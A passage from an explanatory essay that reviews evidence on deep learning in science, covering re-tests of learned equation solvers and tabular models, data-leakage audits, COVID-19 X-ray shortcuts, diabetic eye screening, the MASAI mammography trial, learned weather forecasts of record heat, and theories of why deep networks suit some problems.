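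| Burgers' equation | 12 | 22–75 times faster | 4–10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation, used to find pressure | 2 | 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

In the most cited case, the original team had run its standard program on a grid of 64 by 64 points. A more accurate type of method needed only 7 by 7 cells to match the network, which cut the network's advantage from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 7. The original result was exaggerated, but a sevenfold gain is still useful.

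Weak comparisons are one cause of the excess of positive results, and selective reporting seems to be another. In a random sample of papers on learned equation solvers, 232 abstracts mentioned good or bad results. Of these, 220 mentioned only good ones, 12 mentioned both and none mentioned only bad ones. McGreivy and Hakim then looked at 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to satisfy the equation itself and which specialists know to be slower than standard programs on this kind of problem. Only five gave the relative speed in the abstract, and only seven gave it anywhere. Of the 76 papers that claimed a gain in speed, 61 gave it in the abstract. Teams evidently leave out speed when it is unfavorable. This is stronger evidence of selective reporting than the share of positive abstracts, which could be high because the methods work.

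McGreivy was not a sceptic when he moved from plasma physics to machine learning in 2018, partly for the salaries. In Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, he recalls finding that the methods he tried to build on performed much worse than advertised.

The audit excluded weather, climate and solid mechanics, and the re-runs mostly covered small problems with regular shapes, which standard programs solve extremely quickly. Networks may compare better on larger problems. *Solver-as-Teacher* (2026) measured the time per simulation frame for networks and standard programs on the same graphics processor.

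| Simulation | Standard solver | Network | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers' equation, 160 × 160 grid | 0.2 ms | 7.1 ms | Solver, 36 times |
| Three-dimensional flow, 64 × 64 × 64 grid | 8.6 ms | 8.8 ms | Equal |
| Three-dimensional flow, 96 × 96 × 96 grid | 44.5 ms | 14.8 ms | Network, 3 times |
| Turbulent flow in a channel | 23.3 ms | 8.9 ms | Network, 2.6 times |

The network takes nearly the same time whatever the equation, so it is faster than a conventional solver when each frame needs many small steps or a slow iterative calculation. These timings leave out training. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) re-ran another published neural solver with training included, and found that the network never saved enough time in the full calculation to make up for the time spent training it. The errors were also 2 to 40 times larger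 than the published ones on every non-trivial case, although the re-run used the original designs.

*How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (2026) also found that claimed speedups shrank when the comparison used better classical code. Topology optimization is a method in engineering design for working out where to put material in a part such as a bracket. The paper warns against comparing its figures with the 79% for fluids, because the two audits chose and judged their papers differently.

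### Brain scans

In 2020 Marc-Andre Schulz and colleagues asked whether brain scans behave like the image benchmarks that established deep learning's reputation. They plotted learning curves, which show how accuracy grows with the number of training examples, for linear models, kernel methods that can fit curved boundaries, and deep networks.

On handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, the kernel methods beat the linear models and the deep networks beat both. When the task was to identify a person's sex and age group from scans in UK Biobank, a British health study, the linear models did about as well as the complex ones at every sample size, up to several thousand people, and their accuracy was still rising at the largest size. When the team added noise to the digit and clothing pictures, the advantage of the complex models shrank there too. Noise blurs the boundary between classes,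 so being able to draw an intricate boundary helps a model little.

Anees Abrol and colleagues objected in 2021 that such comparisons often gave the networks features that experts had already computed, which removes the main advantage of deep learning. They trained three-dimensional convolutional networks directly on structural scans, and the networks beat the standard methods by a margin that grew with the number of people in the data.

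The two results are partly compatible, since the second team used a design suited to the layout of a scan. But age and sex are unusually easy to study because every participant has a label. A psychiatric study may have only a few hundred patients, and at that sample size deep networks had little advantage in either set of curves.

### Tables of data

Much scientific data comes as a table, with a row for each patient or sample and a column for each measurement. In 2022, Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues compared neural networks with tree-based methods, such as random forests and gradient boosting, on 45 such datasets. The tree-based methods did better on medium-sized tables of around 10,000 rows, and Ellington and colleagues note that they still did better after extensive tuning.

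Grinsztajn's team also altered the tables to find out why trees had done better than neural networks. Adding columns of useless information hurt ordinary networks more than trees, because a tree splits the data on one column at a time and can ignore the rest. Smoothing the relationship between the columns and the answer hurt trees more than networks, which suggests that real tables contain jumps that a network tends to smooth over. For example, a blood test result may matter only above a threshold. Trees also benefit when each column means something by itself, as it usually does in a table. When the team rotated the data, replacing each column with a mixture of all of them, the networks did better than the trees.

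A different way of training networks has since produced better results on tables than these explanations would suggest. The version of TabPFN that Noah Hollmann, Frank Hutter and colleagues presented in Nature in 2025 is a transformer pretrained on millions of artificial tables that a program generates. The user gives it a whole training table together with the new rows, and it predicts the missing answers in one pass, without changing its weights. In the developers' own comparison, on tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, it took a few seconds to beat combinations of the best older methods that had been tuned for four hours. A successor, TabPFN-2.5, raised the recommended limit to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns later the same year.

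The 2022 finding that trees outperform neural networks on tables was correct for networks trained from scratch on each table, but it did not hold for pretrained ones. TabPFN's developers met Ruder's condition for an "ImageNet moment" by generating millions of examples. TabArena, a continuing comparison that began in 2025, found that pretrained networks led on small tables and that trees were still competitive on larger ones. Chemists who describe molecules by fingerprints, which are also tables, therefore have reason to compare forests and networks again.

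### Data leakage across the sciences

The re-tests described so far checked whether a simpler model would have done as well, while audits check whether the original score was valid. Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had found data leakage in published studies, and in 2023 they counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews.

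"Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science" sorts leakage into eight types in three groups. Four of the types come from failing to keep the training and test data apart. Some studies have no separate test set, and others have duplicates of the same case in both sets. A study may also process the two sets together, for instance by filling gaps in the test data with averages that include the training data.

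The remaining type in this group, using test data to choose a model's inputs, is subtler. Suppose a team measures 20,000 genes in 100 people, picks the 50 genes that best separate the sick from the healthy, and only then sets aside 20 people as a test. The data from those 20 people influenced which genes were picked. Even if every measurement were random noise, some genes would separate the sick from the healthy by luck across all 100 people, so a model using those genes would do well on the test.

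Another type is a feature the model should not have. A program that predicts high blood pressure can score well if one of its inputs is whether the patient takes drugs for it, but the program is then no use for finding undiagnosed patients.

The last three types concern a test set that does not represent the real task. A study may test a model meant to predict the future on cases from before its training data was collected. Merck avoided this problem by splitting its molecules by date. A study may also put one slice of a patient's scan in the training set and another in the test set, so that the model can recognise the patient. Or it may choose its test cases in a biased way, for example by leaving out the borderline ones.

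In some fields the reviewers found leakage nearly everywhere.

| Field and year of review | Papers reviewed | Papers with leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite imaging, 2019 | 17 | 17 |
| Neuropsychiatry, 2020 | 100 | 53 |
| Brain imaging, 2021 | 122 | 18 |
| Radiology, 2022 | 50 | 39 |
| Law, 2023 | 171 | 156 |

These shares do not give an error rate for science as a whole, because the list includes only reviews that found errors, and each review used its own definition and sample. The list's compilers suspect that the total is far too low, and they say in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that medicine probably dominates the list because medical researchers check one another's work more. The growth from 294 papers to 648 therefore reflects more checking at least as much as more mistakes. Leakage is not limited to deep learning. The oldest review dates from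 2001, and many of the affected studies used other methods.

Kapoor and Narayanan examined one case in detail, the prediction of civil wars. Four papers had claimed that complex models such as random forests greatly outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old method. All four had leakage, for example from filling in missing values in the training and test data together. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression. They could find the errors only by examining the code and data, because the errors were not apparent from the text of the papers.

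### Detecting COVID-19 in chest images

In 2021 Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed machine learning models that diagnosed COVID-19, or predicted its course, from chest X-rays and CT scans. Their search of papers from January to early October 2020 found 2,212 studies, of which 415 passed a first screening and 62 passed a quality check. Most of the 62 used deep learning. The reviewers judged that none of the 62 models was fit for clinical use, because of flaws in method or biases in the data.

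Several teams took their healthy or ordinary-pneumonia X-rays from a public collection of children aged one to five and their COVID-19 X-rays from adults, so a network could score well by telling children from adults. Other public datasets had combined earlier ones under new names, so a team could unknowingly train and test on the same pictures. The Princeton list records leakage in 16 of the 62 papers. Roberts and colleagues had excluded the weakest studies before arriving at those 62, so their verdict applies to the stronger part of the literature.

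Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee (2021) trained networks the way many published studies had, with the positive and negative X-rays coming from different sources. The networks were almost perfect on new images from the same sources, but their accuracy fell sharply on images from other hospitals.

To find the cause, the team highlighted the parts of each image that most affected the answer, and trained a second kind of network to redraw negative X-rays so that they looked positive. Both methods showed that in many images the networks were using features outside the lungs, namely the letters that technicians place on the film to mark left and right, the position of the patient's shoulders and the edges of the picture. These features differed between the sources of the images, so they predicted the label. The missing "thank you, Mr President" in the speech benchmark was the same kind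 of shortcut, but a hospital might have relied on this one for a diagnosis.

Testing on other hospitals exposed the fault, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that such testing can miss it when the outside data share the same confounding factor. If every collection takes its COVID-19 patients from intensive care, where staff X-ray people lying down, a network that detects whether a patient is lying down will pass testing on all of them.

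### When a re-test is unfair

Re-testers can make a network look worse than it is by running it badly. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues took some care to avoid this. They asked the developers of each model to check their code, and when the developers of one model, CPA, sent a correction that lowered its score, they kept the original version. For two models, they accepted a set-up that might have favoured the models by leaking test information. But they mostly used default settings, and they used four datasets, all from cancer cells. They also limited fine-tuning to three days, which allowed one large model only five passes through the data.

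The original developers' comparisons may also have been unfair. For example, the linear model in scGPT's comparison appears to have been set up to predict no change for any gene it had not been trained on.

Comparing a newly run model with an older published result causes other problems. Ellington and colleagues did not re-run the deep networks, so any difference in how they rebuilt a task affects only the simple models' results. In 13 of their tasks, the published figure summarised several splits of the data, while the simple model's result came from one. McGreivy and Hakim avoided this in most of their ten repeats by running both methods themselves, and they treated a paper's comparison as fair when they could not tell whether it was. But they specialise in numerical methods, and an engineer without their skill might not get a standard solver to run as fast.

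A network that predicts no better than a linear model may still produce a description of a cell or molecule that is useful for another task, but its developers need to show that separately.

It is harder to judge what a failed re-test implies about the problem itself. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the 2017 contest on children's life outcomes, in which every model did poorly. Before concluding that such outcomes are unpredictable, one must rule out that the sample was too small or that the survey missed something important. The same caution applies to genes. In some datasets, the networks that failed in 2025 had a few hundred perturbations to learn from, and Cole and colleagues saw clear differences between models only with about 2,000 per cell type.

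## Systems in use in clinics, hospitals and weather centres

A network can pass every check described so far and still disappoint in use, because a test set covers only part of the work of a clinic or weather centre. Eye screening, radiology and weather forecasting have the longest records of use, with quite different results.

### Eye screening for people with diabetes

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early, so many countries regularly photograph the eyes of people with diabetes. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues at Google trained networks to read these photographs in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016). They fine-tuned Inception v3, the design that DeepVariant also used, from ImageNet weights on 128,175 photographs. A panel of 54 US ophthalmologists and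 senior trainees had graded each photograph three to seven times. The AUC was 0.991 on new photographs from US screening sites and 0.990 on photographs from three French hospitals.

A clinic needs a yes-or-no answer for each patient, so the team also set a cut-off for referral to a specialist. Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that the system refers, and specificity is the share of the other eyes that it clears.

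| Test photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| US, clear photographs only | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| French, clear photographs only | 96.1% | 93.9% |
| US, with unclear photographs counted as referrals | 96.7% | 84.0% |

The abstract gives only the first two rows of the table. The US set had 9,946 eligible photographs, but the main scores exclude 1,158 of them (12%) that the specialists judged too poor to grade. A clinic cannot leave out patients whose photographs are unclear. When the team counted unclear photographs as referrals, false alarms rose from 6.6% to 16%, probably because the network rejected many pictures that the specialists could read.

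Google then tried the system in Thailand, which had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking pictures to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks. The answer usually came back one to two weeks later, according to *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020). The network could in principle answer within ten minutes. Beede's team visited 11 clinics over eight months, observing and interviewing the nurses.

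MIT Technology Review's article on the study, *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and Google had designed the system to reject images below a certain quality. At first, patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. The system also had to upload every image, and one nurse with a slow connection screened only ten patients in two hours. The system did help when it worked well, and another nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with it.

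The rejections protected the network's accuracy, since a system that rejects the hard pictures scores better on the rest. The team changed the study while it was running. Beede writes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that eye specialists began to review the rejected pictures beside the patient's records, so a rejection no longer led automatically to a referral.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand, with retina specialists checking every image. The network had a sensitivity of 91.4% for sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and both had a specificity of about 95%. But the study left out anyone whose eyes the nurses could not photograph, and the clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, for reasons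 that included unclear pictures and poor eyesight.

In India the same system has screened more than 600,000 people. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, had US ophthalmologists grade a random sample of 4,537 photographs from 45 sites. For the two most severe grades of retinopathy, the network's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. It graded the other four patients with disease this severe as moderate, which still led to a referral. However, only about 37 in 1,000 patients with clear photographs have disease this severe. The network flags 36 of them and about 35 others, so only half of the patients it grades as severe have severe disease.

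Unclear pictures remained a problem. The network rejected 20.9% of the Indian photographs, and 32.5% of those from patients over 60. The ophthalmologists rejected 13.1% overall. Most of the researchers work for Google or its partners, and they kept only images on which all three graders could agree, which may make the network look better than it is. Still, they published a check of a system already in use, and they believe this check is the first on this scale in ophthalmology.

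Screening saves sight only if the patient then sees a specialist, and randomised trials give clearer evidence on this step. In a trial in Rwanda, a network marked 275 patients for referral. One group was told at once, and the other only after a person had graded their pictures. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of the field, 51.5% of the first group went to the specialist, against 39.6% of the second. The same kind of network had selected both groups, so the difference came from how the advice reached them, mainly its speed, not from better detection. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048).

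*The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* summarises the American ACCESS trial, in which every young person offered an eye exam by a neural network during a diabetes visit completed it, compared with 22% of those given an ordinary referral. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that patients screened with AI were almost twice as likely to attend a specialist appointment. According to TMTPost's *AI辅助筛查有助于糖尿病患者及时接受眼科诊疗*, the researchers warned that better screening also needs better access to specialists.

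### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

On 24 November 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now", according to *Should I have become a radiologist?* by Kawthalkar, who was a radiology trainee at the time. Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. A fuller version of the quotation in The New Republic includes the words "It might be 10 years", and those ten years ended in November 2026.

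Hospitals have kept hiring radiologists. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The same article cites a forecast by the American College of Radiology that the supply of radiologists will grow by 26% over 30 years, or less than 1% a year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in Fortune that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. A young doctor writing in The New Republic describes the largest shortage of radiologists in history, with backlogs of months at some centres, and knows a few people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's. If many students did the same, such predictions made the shortage slightly worse, but this anecdote is the only evidence.

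These figures are clearer evidence against the advice to stop training radiologists than against the prediction behind it. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates the two. Hinton was an expert on whether software would learn to read images, but the number of radiologists a country needs depends on much else. For instance, an ageing population and rising cancer rates have increased demand for scans, as Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026) explains. If the number of scans grows faster than each radiologist's output, hospitals need more radiologists even if the software is excellent.

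Radiologists use the software, often to work faster. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) mentions a Mayo radiologist who helped develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. In an interview with Issue Number One, the radiologist Andrew Moriarity compares the present stage to early self-driving cars, which needed more people than ordinary cars.

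Authorisation does not guarantee use either. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first AI system for diabetic retinopathy in 2018, but Brant and colleagues cite a database of 107 million American patients in which doctors billed for AI eye screening only 3,440 times from 2019 to 2023. If one patient in 20 had diabetes, that would be about one screening for every 1,500 diabetic patients over five years. India, which has fewer specialists, screened hundreds of thousands of people with the same kind of technology. The low American figure therefore probably reflects how clinics work and get paid more than how well the networks read photographs.

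### A randomised trial of mammography

The best evidence that AI can improve the reading of medical images comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 to that procedure or to one in which a commercial program first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University, whose researchers led the trial.

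ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the first results were 44% fewer screen readings and 29% more cancers found, with no increase in false positives. The 44% is close to what the design implies. If a share d of women get a second reading, the average falls from 2 readings to 1 + d, a reduction of (1 − d) / 2, so 44% corresponds to a second reading for about one woman in eight.

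Finding more cancers does not always help, because some tumours that screening finds would never have caused harm. According to Nordic Life Science's *AI*, the extra cancers in MASAI were mainly small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The number of interval cancers is a better measure. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. If the program found only harmless tumours, the number of interval cancers would not fall.

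After two years of follow-up, the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers than the standard group, and 27% fewer of subtypes other than luminal A, which usually grows slowly. Sensitivity was significantly higher in the AI group than the standard group's 73.8% (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates.

The trial tested whether the new procedure was worse than the old one by more than a set margin (a non-inferiority design), so it was not designed to show the 12% reduction in interval cancers that news reports described. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, describes the number of these cancers as "comparable". If about 2 women in 1,000 have one, each half of the trial would contain roughly 100, and the two totals would often differ by 14 or so by chance. The safe conclusion is that the new procedure missed no more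 cancers than two radiologists did and nearly halved the reading. Whether it saves lives will take longer to establish. The trial tested one commercial program in a country with organised screening, and a hospital that already uses a single reader has less reading to save.

### Learned weather forecasts

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and uses the laws of physics to calculate how conditions in each one change. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs such a model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), on a 9-kilometre grid (ECMWF announcement, reposted by GeoGarage, 2025).

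A learned weather model is trained on reanalysis data instead of using equations of motion. These data are reconstructions of past weather that combine old observations with a physics-based model. The usual archive is ECMWF's ERA5, and the usual training period is 1979 to 2017. The network takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment, predicts the state some hours later, and uses that prediction as the input for the next step. The archive needs no labelling because each prediction can be compared with the weather that followed, an advantage that Ruder saw in text and that few other sciences share.

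Huawei's Pangu-Weather uses a type of transformer developed for images. Google DeepMind's GraphCast is a graph neural network, like the ones chemists use for molecules. Once trained, such models produce a forecast in minutes on one graphics processor, whereas a physics-based model needs a supercomputer.

ECMWF has moved its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), from experiment to daily operation.

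| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 25 February 2025 | AIFS Single, which makes one forecast at a time, becomes operational |
| 1 July 2025 | AIFS ENS, which makes 51 slightly different forecasts, becomes operational |
| 27 August 2025 | An update to AIFS Single corrects a problem with its rain forecasts |
| 12 May 2026 | Version 2 of both replaces the earlier versions, on the same day as an upgrade of the IFS |

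The rain problem appears in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). The first version had run in tests four times a day since October 2023, but ECMWF evidently did not fix the problem before launch. According to ECMWF (2025), the 51-member version beats leading physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20% for some, though at a coarser resolution. ECMWF reports that with the 2026 upgrade, AIFS Single also forecast waves and snow cover better than the new IFS. The centre builds both systems, so it has less reason than a company would to exaggerate the new one's lead.

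ECMWF runs a learned weather model alongside a physics-based one. The learned model still depends on physics-based systems, which produced its training archive and which use observations to estimate the current weather at the start of each forecast. A few newer learned models forecast directly from observations.

### Record heat

The main doubt about learned weather models is whether they can forecast extremes. Networks trained on mean squared error learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's high will be either 30 or 40 degrees, with equal probability, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 35, which is certain to be wrong and hides the chance of a heatwave. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues compared such models with physics-based ones across the globe and found that the learned models underestimated how often temperature records were broken and by how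 much.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that the comparison was not like for like. A single run of a physics-based model gives one possible course of the weather, which can include an extreme, whereas the learned model gives an average over many. They therefore compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possibilities. One of their scores is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

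CRPS = average of |x − y| − ½ × average of |x − x′|,

where y is the observed value and x and x′ are forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble. The first term penalises distance from the truth, and the second gives credit for admitting uncertainty. In the example above, if the temperature reaches 40, a single forecast of 35 scores 5, while an ensemble with half its members at 30 and half at 40 scores 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, which is better. ECMWF trained AIFS ENS on a score of this kind, as ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* explains.

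Wessel and colleagues tested two learned ensembles on temperatures over land in 2022. WeatherGen is an operational version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, and WeatherNext 2 is a newer system from the same company. A temperature counted as a record if it was above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. The last row of the table shows how often a record was hotter than every forecast in the ensemble.

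| | IFS ensemble | IFS, statistically corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement over the IFS in CRPS, 3 days ahead | | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Improvement in forecasting whether a record falls, 3 days ahead | | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records above every forecast | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

When London broke its temperature record on 19 July 2022, the observed temperature was higher than all 50 forecasts in the physics-based IFS ensemble, both 36 and 12 hours ahead. The learned models, especially WeatherGen, still assigned a substantial probability to temperatures near the one observed. A simple statistical correction, of a kind that weather services already apply, removes much of the IFS ensemble's disadvantage but not all of it.

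These results depend considerably on which data are taken as the true weather. The table uses ECMWF's own estimate of conditions at the start of each forecast, which the two learned models had also trained on. That estimate contains 795,818 records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. When ERA5 was used instead, the IFS was better than both learned models at forecasting whether a record would be broken three days ahead. The learned models were better again when the forecasts were checked against 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. WeatherNext 2's lead fell from 24% to 10%, and about half the station records were above all of its forecasts.

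A second study also found that the learned models had been underrated. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) measures how much information a single forecast carries about records, rather than how accurate its raw value is. GraphCast did better than ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast for every variable, type of record and lead time in the comparison, and Pangu-Weather was competitive, especially on wind. The raw values from such models still understate extremes, so Zhang's warning remains relevant to anyone who uses them directly.

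The learned ensembles probably forecast record heat better than the physics-based one in 2022. The evidence covers only that year and only temperature, which is smooth and well measured. Tropical cyclones and extreme rainfall are rarer and more local, and Wessel and colleagues leave open whether learned models can forecast such events when they are more extreme than any in the historical record. ECMWF has increased the resolution of its physics-based ensemble since 2022.

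### What the tests left out

The gap between testing and use was smallest in weather forecasting. Benchmarks score the same quantities that forecasters predict, and forecasts can be checked against the actual weather within days. Average scores did not show how well models predicted rare events or that they depended on a physics-based starting point, but researchers could measure performance on rare events once they looked.

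In eye screening, the network kept most of its accuracy in Thailand and India. But the 2016 test left out unclear photographs, slow connections and the patient's journey to a specialist, which determined much of what patients experienced. Radiology tests left out even more, because measuring whether a network can name the finding in an image does not show how many scans doctors will order or how many radiologists a hospital will need. The COVID-19 models had failed at an earlier stage, in reading the images.

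Watching a system in use is the only way to find problems that nobody thought to test for, such as the poor lighting in some Thai clinics, but it is much worse at identifying causes. The lighting, the internet connection, the nurses' workload and eventually the rules for unclear pictures all differed between clinics there or changed over time, so nobody can say how many of the extra referrals were due to the network's strictness. Brant and colleagues estimate that the Indian programme has referred at least 22,200 people with severe disease, but without a comparison group they can't tell how many would have reached a doctor anyway. Mayo's staff grew while it adopted AI, but nobody knows how its staffing would have changed without AI.

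Weather centres can isolate a model's effect more easily, because they can start two models from the same conditions every day and score both against the same outcome. A before-and-after comparison across 12 May 2026 would still mix the effects of several upgrades. A randomised trial isolates the effect of whatever it randomises. The trial in Rwanda randomised how patients received their advice. MASAI randomised a whole procedure, which changed the number of readers and also showed them marks on the image, so it cannot show which of the two changes led to the additional cancers being found.

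## Theories of which problems suit deep learning

Deep networks beat older methods at recognizing telephone speech and photographs and at predicting protein shapes. They did little better than simple rules at predicting the effects of genes, and often did worse than standard programs at solving fluid equations. Mathematicians and physicists have tried to explain these differences by the structure of the problems, while people who build and assess the systems more often point to noise, data and shared tests.

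### Functions built from small parts

A classifier is a function that takes many numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and outputs a probability for each label. A network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units, but the number needed may be impossibly large. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) calculate that there are 256^1,000,000 possible greyscale photographs with a million pixels and 256 values per pixel. An arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would need a separate probability for each photograph. Real networks can do this task with millions of weights, so the rules that people care about must be a tiny and special subset of all possible rules.

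Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, describe one such subset, functions built from parts that each depend on only a few variables. An example with eight variables is

f = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈))),

where every h has two inputs. To approximate any smooth function of n variables to within an error ε, a network with one hidden layer needs about ε^(−n/m) units, where m is the number of derivatives the function has. If the function is built from pairs, a deep network with the same tree of connections needs about (n − 1) × ε^(−2/m). The number of variables has moved from the exponent to a multiplier.

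These formulas give the number of units. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, worked out how much data is needed. With N noisy examples of a general smooth function, the squared error of the best possible method shrinks roughly as N^(−2m/(2m+n)). If the function is built from equally smooth parts with at most t variables each, t replaces n, and deep networks can nearly reach that faster rate. The table uses m = 1 and ε = 0.1 and omits constants and logarithms.

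| Variables | Units, one hidden layer | Units, matching deep network | Data needed to halve the error, general function | Data needed to halve the error, built from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 4 times as much | 4 times as much |
| 8 | 100 million | 700 | 32 times | 4 times |
| 32 | 10³² | 3,100 | 131,072 times | 4 times |

The figures for one hidden layer apply to the hardest smooth functions. For functions built from parts, mathematicians have proved only in particular cases that one hidden layer needs more units than a deep network. Lin and colleagues prove this for multiplication. A single hidden layer needs 2^n units to multiply n numbers, or 4.3 billion for 32 numbers. A deep network can multiply them two at a time, with four units for each of the 31 multiplications, or 124 in all.

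This theory fits the speech experiments of Yu and colleagues, in which adding layers helped far more than widening a single layer. It may also explain why deep learning failed in experiments where biologists turned up pairs of genes. Poggio and colleagues point out that depth gives no advantage for addition, even though a sum is built from small parts. Interactions between the genes were rare, so adding their separate effects was nearly right and left a deep network little to learn. Schmidt-Hieber notes that deep learning beats other methods only on large samples, perhaps because its fast convergence rate comes with large constants. That would fit the brain-scan studies, where deep networks had little advantage with a few hundred people.

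### Where the structure might come from

Lin and colleagues base their theory on physics, where things directly affect only their neighbours and the same laws hold everywhere. If a microphone records 400 pressure values in 25 milliseconds, a simple statistical model in which every pair can interact has 80,601 parameters. The model has about 800 if only neighbouring values interact, and three if the interaction is also the same at every moment. Real speech is more complicated, but convolution builds in the same two assumptions.

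They also argue that data often arise in steps. In their toy example, a choice of cat or dog leads to a colouring and a posture, then to a flat image, then to an image with a background. They prove that the best possible classifier can undo such steps one at a time, which is a reason to use many layers.

Poggio and colleagues find the argument from physics unsatisfactory. They think the structure comes from the question asked about an image, not from the image itself. The same scan may show plainly where a tumour is but give little hint of whether the patient will respond to a drug. They say they cannot explain why so many practical questions have the right structure, but they conjecture that the brain's wiring leads people to ask such questions. Their experiment on CIFAR-10 separated convolution's assumption that filters should be local from its assumption that every position should share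 the same weights. Networks with local filters clearly beat networks without them, and most of this advantage remained when each position had its own weights, so locality mattered more than weight sharing.

### Structure that training cannot find

A later paper from Poggio's group shows that the theory rules out few problems. *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) proves that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is built from a manageable number of small parts. This is because any efficient program can be rewritten as a circuit of logic gates with a few inputs each. If predicting civil wars is a computable problem, it probably has this structure too, so the structure alone cannot explain why speech was easier.

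A network that can represent a function may still fail to learn it. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali that if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as cryptographers believe, then there are small circuits that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples of inputs and outputs. A good cipher, for example, consists of simple steps, but its output looks random to anyone without the key. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) therefore argues that the real question is how networks find the functions that work.

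A rival explanation is that the data lie near a surface with few dimensions, as Hinton and colleagues suggested for speech. Danhofer and colleagues reply that the network must still find that surface, and that nobody knows when it can do so efficiently.

Labels for intermediate steps make learning much easier. Danhofer and colleagues show that a network can learn any efficiently computable function if it has training examples for each of the function's small parts. That may be why spatial detail helped with infrared images of prostate tissue when every pixel had a label but not when each tile had only one. The two results come from different studies, however.

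### The noise ceiling

No method can predict an outcome that its inputs do not determine. People transcribe telephone conversations with an error of about 5% and usually name the objects in a photograph correctly, so the recording or picture must contain most of the answer. Scientists seldom have such a guarantee. (Protein structure is a partial exception, because biologists had long thought that a protein's sequence largely determines its shape.)

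Suppose each measurement y is the sum of a part s that the inputs determine and a measurement error e unrelated to them. A perfect model would predict s exactly, and its R² would be

R² = var(s) / (var(s) + var(e)).

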